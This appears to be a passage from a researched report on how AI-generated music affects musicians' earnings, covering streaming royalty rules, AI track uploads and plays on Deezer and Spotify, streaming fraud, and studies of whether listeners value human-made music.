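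Pelly's main example is background music on Spotify. In a 2025 interview with the Californian broadcaster KQED, she traces it to a 2012 study in which Spotify found that many listeners were "lean back" listeners, who wanted to choose a mood and let the music run, so the company built playlists for them. By 2017, Pelly found, Spotify had a programme called Perfect Fit Content. Companies that already commissioned cheap stock music accepted lower royalties, and in return Spotify gave their tracks priority on playlists for relaxing or concentrating. By 2023, such tracks made up over 90% of the music on hundreds of playlists.

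Real musicians recorded this music, but it appeared with invented artist names and biographies. The musicians usually received an upfront fee and rarely got royalties. Many told Pelly that they didn't know what happened to a track after they submitted it. These details come from Pelly's reporting, and the interview includes no reply from Spotify.

Pelly's account shows that before AI could make finished songs, a streaming service already had a financial reason and a way to replace recordings it paid more for. It also gives some support to the displacement argument, because many listeners apparently accepted artists who didn't exist.

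Critics also object to Spotify's rule, in force since 2024, that tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year earn no recording royalties. Songwriters still receive royalties on these tracks, according to RouteNote's *Spotify to still pay publishing royalties below 1k streams*. Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) defends the rule on the grounds that these tracks earned two cents a month on average, often too little for the uploader to withdraw. Together they had about 0.5% of streams. Spotify says it keeps none of the money and divides it among the other tracks.

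Half a per cent of a $10 billion royalty pool is about $50 million a year. Tony van Veen, in *Spotify Responds*, puts the cost to artists at $47 million, though Spotify disputes some of the data. For most individual musicians the effect is tiny. Someone with 100 average tracks below the 1,000-stream threshold loses $24 a year, and someone who earns $10,000 from tracks above it gains about $50. In Loudest's *Spotify’s 1,000-Stream Threshold Faces Criticism From Southeast European Indie Labels*, a Bulgarian industry association complains that labels with large back catalogues have more to lose.

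The threshold may still be unfair. The Trichordist argues in *Spotify's Royalty Threshold Is Conscious Parallelism Reshaping the Music Business* (2025) that unpaid tracks help Spotify keep listeners and sell advertising. But the rule can't explain why so few musicians earn a full-time living, and it also denies recording royalties to the many AI-generated tracks that hardly anyone plays.

Other rules matter more to musicians who have an audience. Bhargava and colleagues criticise Discovery Mode, in which Spotify's algorithms promote a track in exchange for a lower royalty rate. Emerging artists must accept less money or risk being heard less. Some critics also want to replace pro-rata payment with user-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's fee only among the tracks that subscriber played.

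### What organised musicians want

On 12 October 2026, the American musicians' organisation United Musicians and Allied Workers demanded that everyone in the industry, from software developers to retailers, label AI-generated music, and that streaming services refuse to accept it. The organisation also wants Congress to pass the Living Wage for Musicians Act, which would regulate streaming services and require them to pay human recording artists directly.

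UMAW was already campaigning for better streaming pay, and its new demands add AI to that campaign. A ban would end dilution by AI-generated tracks if services could detect them all, but it wouldn't change how money is divided among human musicians. The Act is meant to change that division. Neither the ban nor the Act would bring back a commission from an advertiser who now generates music in-house.

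UMAW's statement may also define generative AI music too narrowly, as music created fully by systems trained without consent on existing work. Read literally, that might exclude songs from Suno's newest models, which Suno trained on catalogues licensed from Warner and BMG. UMAW may well answer that a label's consent doesn't count as the musician's consent.

Many musicians both blame the payment rules and fear AI. In *We Need a Union*, a petition to the American Federation of Musicians, Kevin Ray warns that all recording musicians face "mass displacement and devaluation" unless the union also bargains for independent musicians.

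### Where the positions conflict

People who expect demand to last can accept that AI songs cost almost nothing and sound human. They reject the displacement argument's predictions that most paying customers will switch to AI music and that concerts, teaching and other remaining work will pay too little to live on. They can concede that library composers will lose their work, as Bain nearly does.

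Critics of the payment rules and people who believe in displacement disagree mainly about why musicians struggle to earn a living. If every AI generator disappeared tomorrow, the displacement argument implies that threatened livings would be safe, but the critics would expect most musicians to stay as poor as they were in 2023. If AI stayed and governments rewrote the streaming rules, the critics would expect many more musicians to earn a living. Someone who believes in displacement would expect little change, especially for composers whose clients have left.

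But low incomes before AI don't refute the displacement argument, which is about the minority who did earn a living. In the British census, 82% of respondents already earned less than the median wage, and we can't predict from that what will happen to the other 18%.

All three positions could be right about different musicians. A wedding band may keep its bookings while a composer of library music loses most of her income to AI and a singer with a modest following loses most of hers to bad streaming terms. Even if people keep paying for human music, far fewer musicians could earn a living from it if most of the money goes to a few stars.

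The two camps disagree on six factual questions. Not everyone in each camp has answered all six, so some of the answers below are inferred from their reasoning.

| Question | AI displaces musicians | Demand for people lasts | Payment rules decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of streaming goes to AI music? | A large and growing share | Little outside background music | As much as the services promote and pay for |
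| Do listeners pay more for music they know is human? | Too few, or too little | Yes, and more as they get richer | Some do, but little of the money reaches most musicians |
| How many commissions do buyers replace with AI? | Most, including beginners' jobs | Mainly cheap and background work | It depends on contracts and union bargaining |
| How many livings can concerts and loyal fans support? | Far fewer than today's profession needs | Enough to keep a large profession | Few, unless musicians get better terms |
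| Do AI companies' licence fees reach the musicians who lose work? | Too little to replace lost work | Useful, but not essential | Only if the contracts require it |
| Would new payment rules or public money create more full-time livings? | Few, once customers have left | Some, but demand matters more | Many |

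## How much AI music people stream and what it takes from royalties

Between a third and a half of the new tracks that reach large streaming services are now AI-generated, but people seldom play them. Excluding fraudulent plays, AI-generated tracks seem to get well under 1% of listening, far below the 5% of streaming revenue that PMP Strategy assumed for 2025. So far, human musicians have lost very little streaming income to AI. Whether that continues depends partly on what the services promote.

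### Uploads and plays on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures. Since January 2025 it has used software that recognises AI-generated tracks by faint traces that the generators leave in the sound. Totals in Ingham's *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (2026) suggest that about 10,000 such tracks arrived each day that month. By April 2025 there were about 20,000 a day, or 18% of uploads, according to McEvoy's *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (2025). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports an average of 90,000 a day in June 2026, with AI tracks making up more than half of all new music on the busiest days.

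Human musicians uploaded about 90,000 tracks a day in January 2025 and 95,000 in April 2026, so nearly all the growth in uploads came from AI. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) still reported nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, a month after Suno began limiting downloads, though Deezer may have repeated its June count.

AI-generated tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. McEvoy explains that a few unknown songs with millions of plays look suspicious, but AI lets fraudsters generate hundreds of thousands of songs and play each one just a few thousand times. Michael Smith, an American musician who did this, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in March 2026, according to *AI Slop Now Floods Half of All Music Uploads*. Prosecutors said his bots had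 earned $8 million.

Most streaming fraud still uses music that wasn't made by AI. If 85% of AI music streams are fraudulent, those fraudulent streams make up 0.9% to 2.6% of all streams on Deezer, or roughly a tenth to a third of all fraud on the platform.

That leaves 0.15% to 0.45% of streams in which somebody was probably listening to AI music, and this share may not be growing. The Verge's *AI music is flooding streaming services but who wants it* (2026) reports that AI music rose from about 0.5% of Deezer's streams in early November 2025 to perhaps only 1% in April 2026, while the fraudulent share of those AI streams rose from "up to 70 percent" to 85%. On these rough numbers, genuine plays made up about 0.15% of all streams on both dates, so people were playing AI music about as much as before, although The Verge infers that they are seeking it out less often.

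### Why Deezer's figures don't measure free demand

Deezer never recommends the AI-generated tracks it detects, and its editors leave them out of their playlists. Subscribers mostly hear these tracks by searching for them, following a link or importing a playlist from another service. Deezer says this is why AI music gets so few streams. Its figures therefore show how much AI music people play when a service doesn't promote it, and people might play more if the service treated it like other music.

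Of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). One track among hundreds is very little listening, but AI music does reach ordinary listeners, most of whom believe they have none in their playlists.

People also listen to little AI music on Apple Music. More than a third of the tracks it receives are fully AI-generated, but they get less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. Apple accepts AI music and removes a song if most of its plays are manipulated. Apple announced no general ban on recommending AI tracks in its May 2026 letter to the industry, as described in 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*, so its figure may be closer than Deezer's to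 what people would play without such a ban.

Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on artists who don't seem to be real people, and by default it no longer recommends them. Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* explains that the badge describes the artist's identity, not how the music was made, so Spotify can still recommend a real person who uploads generated songs. But Spotify's figures from after the change will have much the same weakness as Deezer's, so data from before September is more useful.

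### What people played on Spotify

The best data come from *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026), a study by computer scientists at the University of Chicago. They combined a list, published by the pirate library Anna's Archive, of 256 million Spotify tracks with tracks they had collected themselves. Removing duplicates left about 185 million tracks, of which 53 million had come out since January 2024. The researchers looked up these newer tracks on Deezer and were able to copy its AI labels for 40.7 million of them. Most of the rest came from countries where Deezer isn't available, such as India and Russia. They then checked how often people played the tracks between January and May 2026.

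In those five months, 92.7% of the AI-generated tracks and 67.5% of the human-made tracks had fewer than 1,000 plays, so a human-made track was more than four times as likely to reach 1,000. The gap was wider at 100,000 plays, which one in a hundred human-made tracks reached, compared with one in a thousand AI-generated tracks.

AI artists also find it harder to build a following. After a first big hit, human musicians' new tracks typically got 16 times as many plays a day as their earlier ones, while AI artists' new tracks got only five times as many.

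Wu and colleagues estimate that AI-generated tracks earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties, or $13.4 million in five months. Only about 7% of the tracks earned anything. Three quarters of those earned less than $10, and 1,632 earned more than $1,000.

Spotify had no policy against recommending AI music at the time, so these results are better evidence of demand than Deezer's. Even so, its algorithms rarely recommended AI music. When Wu and colleagues followed recommendations from track to track, only 1.2% of the 33 million tracks they reached were AI-generated. Weak demand may be the cause, because recommendation algorithms respond to what people play.

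The 0.3% figure is probably somewhat too low. The main list of tracks ends in November 2025, so it leaves out nearly all the AI music uploaded since then. Deezer's detector is also easy to fool. Wu and colleagues slightly altered 20 Suno songs, for instance by compressing the file or adding reverb, and Deezer labeled none of them as AI. Deezer told them it had found little evidence of uploaders trying this. Even if the true share were three times as high, it would be under 1%.

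AI music is already a more serious competitor among new releases. Wu and colleagues call a track a "hit" if it gets at least 6,000 plays a month, which earns about $200 a year. AI artists released about 8,500 of these tracks in the latest month studied, while human musicians averaged 72,000 a month in late 2025. So roughly one in ten new tracks with a modest audience was AI-generated. Plays of older songs, which are almost all human-made, keep AI's overall share low. That share could rise as AI-generated tracks accumulate, even if new ones don't get more popular.

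AI music is easy to get onto streaming services. Independent musicians upload through distributors, companies that deliver tracks to the services for a fee or a commission. In late 2025, Wu and colleagues invented several artists and sent eight AI-generated songs to each of 11 distributors. Nine distributors accepted all eight songs, one accepted a single song and one accepted none, so 73 of the 88 got through. Five had rules against AI-generated music, but four of those five accepted all eight songs. Spotify then accepted all 73.

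Someone who made 6,000 songs a year spent about two cents to generate and distribute each one, so one song that earned $200 could pay for 10,000 that earned nothing. Suno's download limits now imply a cost of 40 to 50 cents a song, at which $200 pays for only 400 or 500. Uploaders can get around the limits by using Suno's production software or free models that run on a home computer.

### Popular AI artists and listening inside Suno

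A few AI artists have larger audiences than most human musicians. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026), from the data company Luminate, lists 14 of them. The R&B singer Xania Monet had 117 million US streams by 26 February 2026, and the country act Breaking Rust had 71 million. None of the leading acts passed 9 million US streams in a week. At about 0.28 cents a play, the rate implied by the Chicago definition of a hit, Monet's streams would have earned about $325,000, though the count includes video plays, which usually pay less. Telisha Jones, who created Monet, could probably live on that for some years.

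The 14 artists together had about 520 million streams, less than five times Monet's total, so success is concentrated among AI artists too. Schomer notes that their audiences first jumped when Suno improved its models, and that recommendation algorithms may also have helped.

These counts leave out songs played inside Suno. In September 2025, users played 20 million minutes a day there, equal to nearly 7 million three-minute songs. The Chicago royalty estimate implies about 32 million plays a day for AI-generated tracks on Spotify in early 2026. Adding Suno's plays would raise that by about a fifth, or more if listening there has grown since.

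Listening to music on Suno doesn't directly reduce the royalty pool, because a Spotify subscriber who spends the evening on Suno still pays Spotify the same fee. Musicians lose money only if people cancel their subscriptions or never subscribe. This may be happening in China, where Tencent Music has blamed "unauthorized AI-generated content" for slower subscription growth, according to *AI Slop Now Accounts for 44% of New Music Uploads*. But Tencent Music was also accusing its competitors of filling their libraries with such music, so it had an interest in blaming it.

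### What AI-generated tracks take from the royalty pool

Suppose a streaming service pays out a fixed royalty pool P, and AI-generated tracks get a share s of the streams that earn royalties. Under pro-rata payment, the owners of those tracks receive s × P and human musicians receive (1 − s) × P. Without AI music, human musicians would have received the whole pool, so their royalties from the service fall by the fraction s.

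Human musicians lose the same total whether people play AI music instead of theirs or in addition to it, but the loss is divided differently. Extra plays, such as those by bots, reduce every human musician's streaming income by the same percentage. When listeners switch to AI music, the musicians they used to play lose the income. If sleep music had 10% of all streams and AI-generated tracks replaced half of it, human musicians as a group would lose 5% of their streaming income. People who make sleep music would lose half of theirs, and everyone else would lose nothing.

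The invented British musician earns £5,000 a year in royalties. If all of it came from streaming and she lost the average percentage, AI music would cost her these amounts:

| Situation | AI share of paid streams | Her yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, with fraudulent streams removed | 0.16–0.49% | £8–£24 |
| Spotify, early 2026 | 0.3% | £15 |
| Deezer, if it paid for fraudulent streams | 1–3% | £50–£150 |
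| PMP Strategy's assumption for 2028 | 20% | £1,000 |

The shares in the first row are slightly higher than 0.15% and 0.45% because removing all fraud also reduces the total number of streams.

Dilution is currently far too small to determine whether anyone can live from music. Even a 20% share would cost this musician much less than the £9,100 she would lose if AI took 57% of her commissions. A share that large would matter more to a recording artist whose income comes mainly from streaming.

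In *a modest proposal*, the musician dadadrummer (2026) thinks AI music's present share of streams is already serious. Its 1% to 3% on Deezer is comparable to the 1.7% of streams that Taylor Swift got in 2023, when she broke all records. Excluding fraudulent streams, though, AI music's share is only about a tenth to a quarter of Swift's.

Services that catch less fraud than Deezer lose more to it. Morgan Hayduk, who runs the fraud-detection company Beatdapp, told McEvoy that each percentage point of streaming is worth "a couple hundred million" dollars a year, and put the loss at a billion dollars or more. That figure is plausible for all streaming fraud if services fail to catch most of it. But McEvoy ties it to AI's 18% share of uploads, which is a poor guide to AI's share of streams. If AI fraud were as common everywhere as on Deezer and no service caught any of it, it would take roughly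 $170 million to $510 million a year from royalties.

AI music's share would have to double about every five months to grow from 0.3% in early 2026 to 20% by mid-2028. Its share on Deezer doubled between November 2025 and April 2026, but nearly all of that growth was fraud. Reaching 20% would require far more genuine listening than there has been so far, and probably a large service that promotes AI music.

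Spotify might become that service despite its new rule on AI personas. In May 2026 it presented a tool, licensed by Universal, that will let users make AI remixes and covers available to everyone on Spotify. Ingham reports that Spotify's co-chief executive Alex Norström expects one song to become "10,000 songs, 100,000 songs". If people play these versions instead of other musicians' songs, those musicians lose streaming income, even if the original artist is paid for the remix.

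### How user-centric payment would change the result

dadadrummer wants streaming services to replace the shared pool with user-centric payment. Imagine a service with two subscribers who each pay €10 a month, of which €7 goes to royalties. The first plays 100 tracks, all by human musicians. What human musicians receive from the total of €14 depends on the second subscriber:

| Second subscriber | Human musicians get (pro-rata) | Human musicians get (user-centric) |
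|---|---|---|
| Plays 100 human-made and 300 AI-generated tracks | €5.60 | €8.75 |
| Is a bot that plays 900 AI-generated tracks | €1.40 | €7.00 |
| Plays only 25 tracks, all AI-generated | €11.20 | €7.00 |

In the first row, human musicians have 200 of the 500 plays, so pro-rata payment gives them 40% of the €14. User-centric payment gives them all of the first subscriber's €7 and a quarter of the second's.

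User-centric payment works best against bots. The fraudster in the second row spends €10 on a subscription and collects €12.60 under pro-rata payment, but only €7 under user-centric payment, so he loses money. Deezer has a milder form of this protection, since a user's streams beyond the first 1,000 earn much less, according to McEvoy. A fraudster who uses stolen accounts could still profit under either system.

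The third row shows that switching to user-centric payment can also hurt human musicians. If someone plays little music and all of it is AI-generated, human musicians lose more under this system because the whole €7 goes to AI tracks. They gain overall only if people who like AI music play more tracks than average. People who leave background music on all day probably do, but the Chicago data don't show who plays what.

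dadadrummer argues that human artists would earn the same however much AI music people upload. This is true as long as their own listeners ignore it, but an AI-generated track that nobody plays takes nothing under pro-rata payment either. User-centric payment protects musicians from what other people's subscriptions play. It cannot bring back a fan who now prefers AI music, and it adds no money to the pool. While AI music earns about 0.3% of royalties, the change would mainly move money between human musicians.

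### What happened to authors

The number of new books also surged, somewhat earlier than music. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that new ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran the opening pages of about 48,000 books through an AI detector and found that the share with AI-written text rose from close to zero in 2022 to more than 60% during 2025.

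As with AI music, people mostly ignored AI books. Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of reader ratings as a measure of sales. AI books got about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. The number of human-written books and their readership stayed about the same.

To see whether AI had driven out established authors, researchers collected all 479,650 books released in eight smaller categories, such as fantasy and travel in the United States, between 2008 and 2025. After adjusting for career length, they found that authors who had started before language models spread published at a stable rate until mid-2023 and published more from 2024.

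This is encouraging, but Reimers and Waldfogel counted books, not income. Their measure would not count an author as displaced if she published three books a year instead of two but earned less overall. Some of the additional books may be partly AI-written, since about a tenth of established authors' recent books contained AI text. The flat number of human uploads to Deezer has the same weakness, because musicians can keep releasing songs that no longer pay.

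An author who sells an ebook gets her share of its price however many other books there are, so her royalties aren't diluted the way streaming royalties are. Readers also usually choose a book deliberately, so a bookshop can't replace an author as easily as a streaming service can replace the tracks on a mood playlist.

Human authors' lead is also shrinking. In the smaller categories, an AI book got about a ninth as many ratings as a comparable human-written book in 2023, and more than a fifth as many in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel found that most of the gap exists because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. The penalty for using AI also fell over time for the same author, which they attribute to better models. If music follows the same path, AI-generated tracks will do better in a few years than today's low play counts suggest.

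Reimers and Waldfogel contrast their result for books with three studies of image markets, which found that AI substantially crowded out human work. One of those studies examined a large marketplace for stock images, where customers license ready-made pictures. Production music is sold in much the same way, so composers who write for music libraries have more reason to be worried by the stock-image results than reassured by the book results.

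## Whether listeners pay more for music made by people

Most people say they prefer music made by people, and some like a song less once they learn that AI generated it. There is much less evidence that they would pay more for human music, and a streaming subscription gives them no way to do so. Listeners who would pay more also need to know whether a person or AI made a track, and Apple Music and Spotify mostly rely on record companies and distributors to report this.

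### What listeners can hear

In October 2025 the polling firm Ipsos played three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked them which, if any, were fully AI-generated. Deezer paid for the test, and its press officer, Wendel, reported that 97% of people failed.

The journalist O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that people had to judge all three tracks correctly to pass. Someone who flipped a coin for each track would pass 12.5% of the time, so the participants did much worse than chance. Most people probably assume that a person made a song unless something sounds wrong. Someone who guessed "human" at random four times out of five would pass a test with two AI tracks and one human track only 3.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The result therefore fits listeners who hear no difference and usually assume a human,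 and doesn't have to mean that AI music sounds more human than human music.

O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people. One got all three right, and 43% of the individual answers were correct, close to the 40% expected from the blind guesser. Several people answered that one song was real because it sounded so obviously AI that they thought it had to be a trick. Ten listeners are too few for a firm conclusion, and three tracks are a poor sample of AI music.

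Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) used a fairer test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They collected songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 and paired them with songs that independent musicians had released before AI generators existed. They analysed the answers of 308 people, mostly Portuguese speakers, who judged four pairs each. Listeners named one of the two songs as the AI one in 57% of cases. Those answers were right 53% of the time for randomly paired songs, no better than chance, but 66% of the time when the two songs sounded alike. For similar songs with lyrics, the figure was 75%. Listeners probably do better with similar songs because fewer differences distract them.

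People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who knew AI music services. Older people did worse. Suno has since replaced its models, so listeners would probably find the task harder today.

Human musicians therefore can't rely on sounding different. They can charge more for being human only if listeners know they are human and care about it.

### What people say about AI music

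Ipsos surveyed another 9,000 people for Deezer in 2026. Wendel reports that 72% of streaming users want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music, and that 69% of all respondents think such music threatens musicians' livelihoods. Fewer streaming users intend to avoid it. According to *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), 43% would skip a fully AI-generated song and 41% would like to filter such songs out, while 61% would listen at least once out of curiosity.

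The share of Americans who see AI as a valuable tool for musicians has fallen 17 percentage points in a year, to 37%, compared with 61% of Brazilians.

Luminate found a similar decline, according to *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (NPR, Michigan Public). Net interest in AI music, the share of people comfortable with it minus the share uncomfortable, fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. About a third of people were indifferent, which implies that roughly 43% were uncomfortable and 23% comfortable in November. The decline was largest among young people. People particularly disliked new AI songs in the style of an existing artist, which could be a problem for the AI remixes that Spotify plans to offer.

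Luminate didn't ask people why they had changed their minds. Its analyst Schomer suggests that artists' campaigns against AI, or young people's worries about jobs, may have contributed.

Many people who dislike AI music probably listen to some of it unknowingly. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists. Among Deezer's new subscribers, however, 57% had at least one. If the same is true of streaming users in general, at least 31% of them have an AI-generated track without knowing it.

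### What a label changes

Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, ran three studies with German-speaking participants. In the first, they asked 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021 what they thought of AI music. Hardly anyone had heard any at the time, and most did not object to it. In the second, 425 people rated electronic dance music in 2024. Telling them that AI had generated the music did not lower their ratings, whether or not the songs had vocals.

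The third study, also from 2024, is the most relevant to musicians' income. It involved 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music. The researchers varied whether a song was human-made or AI-generated, and whether the listener knew this. They measured how likely people were to listen again and how much they would pay to hear the song.

People who didn't know who had made the songs slightly preferred the AI-generated ones and would pay the same for both kinds. Learning that a song was AI-generated made them less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it. In their summary for the economics site ProMarket, Friedrichsen and colleagues attribute this effect mainly to pop listeners but don't give its size. Pop listeners may care more because they often follow a singer as a person, while many people use dance music for parties or exercise.

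So the human songs earned no premium for how they sounded. The AI songs date from 2024, so a repeat with current models might show a stronger preference for AI when listeners don't know which songs are which. Whether the AI label would still put people off depends more on what they think of AI. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) tested 178 people and found that their general attitude to AI was the best predictor of how much they liked AI-generated music.

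Labels can also change how people listen. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played 300 Americans eight short piano pieces, four composed by people and four by a program called AIVA. The researchers labeled each piece "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" at random, regardless of who had composed it. Participants imagined a story during 57% of the pieces with the human label and 50% of those with the AI label. They also rated their stories as slightly less engaging under the AI label (3.23 versus 3.42 on a six-point scale), a difference of about a sixth of the normal spread between answers. Who had actually composed the piece made no clear difference.

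Wu and Holmes didn't measure payment, and a listener who imagines fewer stories may still enjoy the music. They also used computer renderings of piano music, with no singer or artist for listeners to care about, so the results may not apply to pop songs.

For songs, listening seems to remove much of the prejudice against AI. *Liking Without Endorsing*, by Edelblum and Poe, found that people expected to enjoy AI-generated music less, but the difference shrank once they had listened. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports that 88% of people preferred human-made music in principle, but after 60 seconds of listening, they rated a song just as highly when it was labelled as AI as when it was labelled as human. But they were still 15–25% less willing to endorse songs labelled as AI, for instance by playing them again, looking up the artist or sharing them.

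This reluctance could matter more to musicians than the ratings, because people who look up an artist and tell their friends are the most likely to buy concert tickets later. The reluctance is also consistent with the weak followings that AI artists build on Spotify after a first hit.

PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study in Singapore in which labeling a pop song as AI-generated did not make listeners less likely to say they would buy it. They also reported more happiness and awe when they believed the song was AI-generated. This conflicts with the German result for pop listeners, perhaps partly because attitudes to AI differ between countries.

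People's opinions of a song may also be a poor guide to its effect on them. For *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri played people calm and upbeat songs, some by Suno and some by human composers. According to MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say*, the human-composed songs were better at producing the intended emotion, even when listeners said they preferred the AI ones. But the study used only four songs, and the human-composed ones came from Myndstream, the wellness music company where Ray Chaudhuri works.

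### Whether opinions change what people pay

People who rate a work lower because AI made it may still pay as much for it. Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, using a short story instead of a song. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew AI had.

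Abel and Johnson stopped the story in the middle and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing work they would do, to see the ending. The computer then picked a price at random. Readers who had bid at least that much got the ending and paid the random price, even if their bid was higher. The others paid nothing and didn't see the ending. Bidding low couldn't reduce the price and only increased the risk of missing the ending, so readers had good reason to bid what it was worth to them.

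Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than those who believed a human had written it. The average reader in the first group gave it a lower rating than about 61% of the second group. But the average bid was about 18 cents, and the two groups differed by only 0.2 cents, or 1.1%. The time they offered to work differed by 1.7%. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

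Among readers, 37% said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, those who knew about the AI rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but they bid no less.

This should make us cautious about surveys in which people promise to support human musicians, especially since Edelblum and Poe found that the AI penalty lasts longer for writing than for music. But Abel and Johnson's test may miss some of the reasons people pay for music. Nearly two thirds of the readers who said they would pay more for human writing gave writers' livelihoods as a reason, but the money in the experiment didn't go to any writer. A fan who buys an album knows that some of the money reaches the musician. The readers had also started the story before they bid, and their bids were private, so they couldn't show anyone that they supported human authors.

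Sales also offer some evidence. DW reported that "Walk My Walk", by the AI country act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country song downloads in November 2025. The buyers paid for the song when they could have streamed it. But few people still buy downloads, so a song doesn't need many buyers to reach number one, and some buyers may not have known that the singer didn't exist.

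### What a preference is worth on a streaming service

On a streaming service, a subscriber who prefers human music can't pay more for it. They can only play it more often, which moves small amounts of money within the royalty pool.

If AI-generated tracks reached the 20% of streams that PMP Strategy assumed for 2028, the invented British musician with £5,000 in royalties would lose £1,000 a year. If labels led listeners to replace a fifth of those AI plays with human music, roughly the middle of Edelblum and Poe's range, AI's share would fall to 16% and her loss to £800. If listeners replaced 43% of AI plays, the share of users who told Ipsos they would skip such songs, her loss would be £570. At AI's current share on Spotify, about 0.3%, a label that ended all AI listening would bring her only £15 a year.

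Friedrichsen and colleagues see a larger danger, which is that listeners may become less willing to pay for a subscription if the service fills up with music they know is AI-generated and value less. The whole royalty pool would then shrink, including the part that goes to human musicians. Services therefore have a commercial reason to keep human music easy to find.

A premium could be worth much more where people pay a particular musician, as they do for albums, tickets or fan subscriptions.

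### Why a premium needs reliable labels

Suppose a fan would pay €10 for an album she knew was made by people, and €8 for an equally good one she knew was AI-generated. If she can't tell them apart and believes that half of all albums are AI-generated, either album is worth €9 to her on average. The uncertainty costs the human musician €1 and earns the seller of the AI album €1. If she believes that nine albums in ten are AI-generated, she will pay only €8.20, which leaves the human musician a premium of just €0.20.

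An unreliable label has much the same effect. In Wu and Holmes's experiment, people responded to the label regardless of who had composed the piece, so a seller who falsely presents an AI-generated track as human can collect the same premium as a real musician. This gives sellers a reason to lie, and a "human" label loses value as more of them do.

Listeners' suspicion that music is AI-generated may already harm musicians who have never used AI. In an earlier study, Wu and Holmes played six unlabelled human compositions to 99 people. The more strongly listeners believed that a computer had written a piece, the less likely they were to imagine a story while hearing it. It is also possible that they suspected a computer because the piece suggested no story. In Figueiredo and colleagues' test, listeners answered 20% of the time that both songs in a pair were AI-generated, although one was always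 human-made.

### Self-reported labels, detection and badges

Streaming services introduced several kinds of label in 2025 and 2026:

| Label | Introduced | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's AI tag | June 2025 | Deezer, using detection software | Fully AI-generated music |
| Apple's Transparency Tags | March 2026 | Record companies and distributors | AI use in the music they deliver |
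| Spotify's AI Credits | April 2026, as a test | Record companies and distributors | AI use, listed in the song credits |
| Verified by Spotify | April 2026 | Spotify | The artist's profile |
| Spotify's AI Persona badge | September 2026 | Spotify | Whether the artist seems to be a real person |

Apple's tags and Spotify's credits depend on uploaders being honest, as Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* explains. This works for musicians who are happy to say how they used AI, but an uploader who expects to lose listeners by admitting that a track is AI-generated has good reason not to disclose it. A musician who reports a small use of AI could then have a tag on her song while a fully generated song has none, so listeners can't take a missing tag as proof that people made the music.

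Deezer's software avoids this problem because it examines the sound. Wendel reports that Deezer had tagged over 14 million albums by October 2026. The software recognises music from the most popular generators, and Deezer can add others if it has examples to train on. The software is much less reliable when people alter their tracks to hide where they came from.

Detection tools can also help listeners whose streaming services don't use them. CNEWS's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a free Deezer tool, launched in June 2026, that checks playlists from any streaming service for AI-generated songs. Billboard uses Deezer's software to identify AI-generated songs in its charts, according to Music Business Worldwide.

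In December 2026 Deezer plans to let subscribers remove fully AI-generated songs from their search results. In surveys, 41% to 45% of streaming users said they would like such a filter. If Deezer publishes how many subscribers turn it on, that figure will be a better measure than the surveys of how much they care. It won't show whether they would pay more for human music, because the filter costs nothing extra.

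Badges can instead mark human artists. Spotify doesn't give its "Verified by Spotify" badge to profiles that appear to consist mainly of AI-generated music or AI personas. This helps listeners avoid invented bands such as The Velvet Sundown. But the badge applies to the artist rather than to each recording, so a verified singer could still release a generated song. Concerts and films of recording sessions are better evidence that someone can play.

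### What to do about AI-assisted music

In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 80% of people wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. In France, slightly more people wanted a label on AI-assisted music (90%) than on fully AI-generated music (88%). But across the eight countries surveyed, 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% rejected a complete track with little human involvement. In Germany, 57% objected to a favourite act using a voice that isn't their own.

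A simple "made with AI" label would hide these differences. Many professional musicians already use AI for part of their work, and they would lose part of any premium for human work if they had to use the same label as someone who typed one sentence into Suno. But if AI-assisted music needed no label, an uploader could sing one line over a generated track and avoid the label by calling it AI-assisted.

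Xania Monet's songs are hard to classify as made by a person or by AI. Telisha Jones writes the lyrics, and the AI tool Suno generates the music and vocals. A listener who cares mainly about lyrics may reasonably feel that a person wrote the songs.

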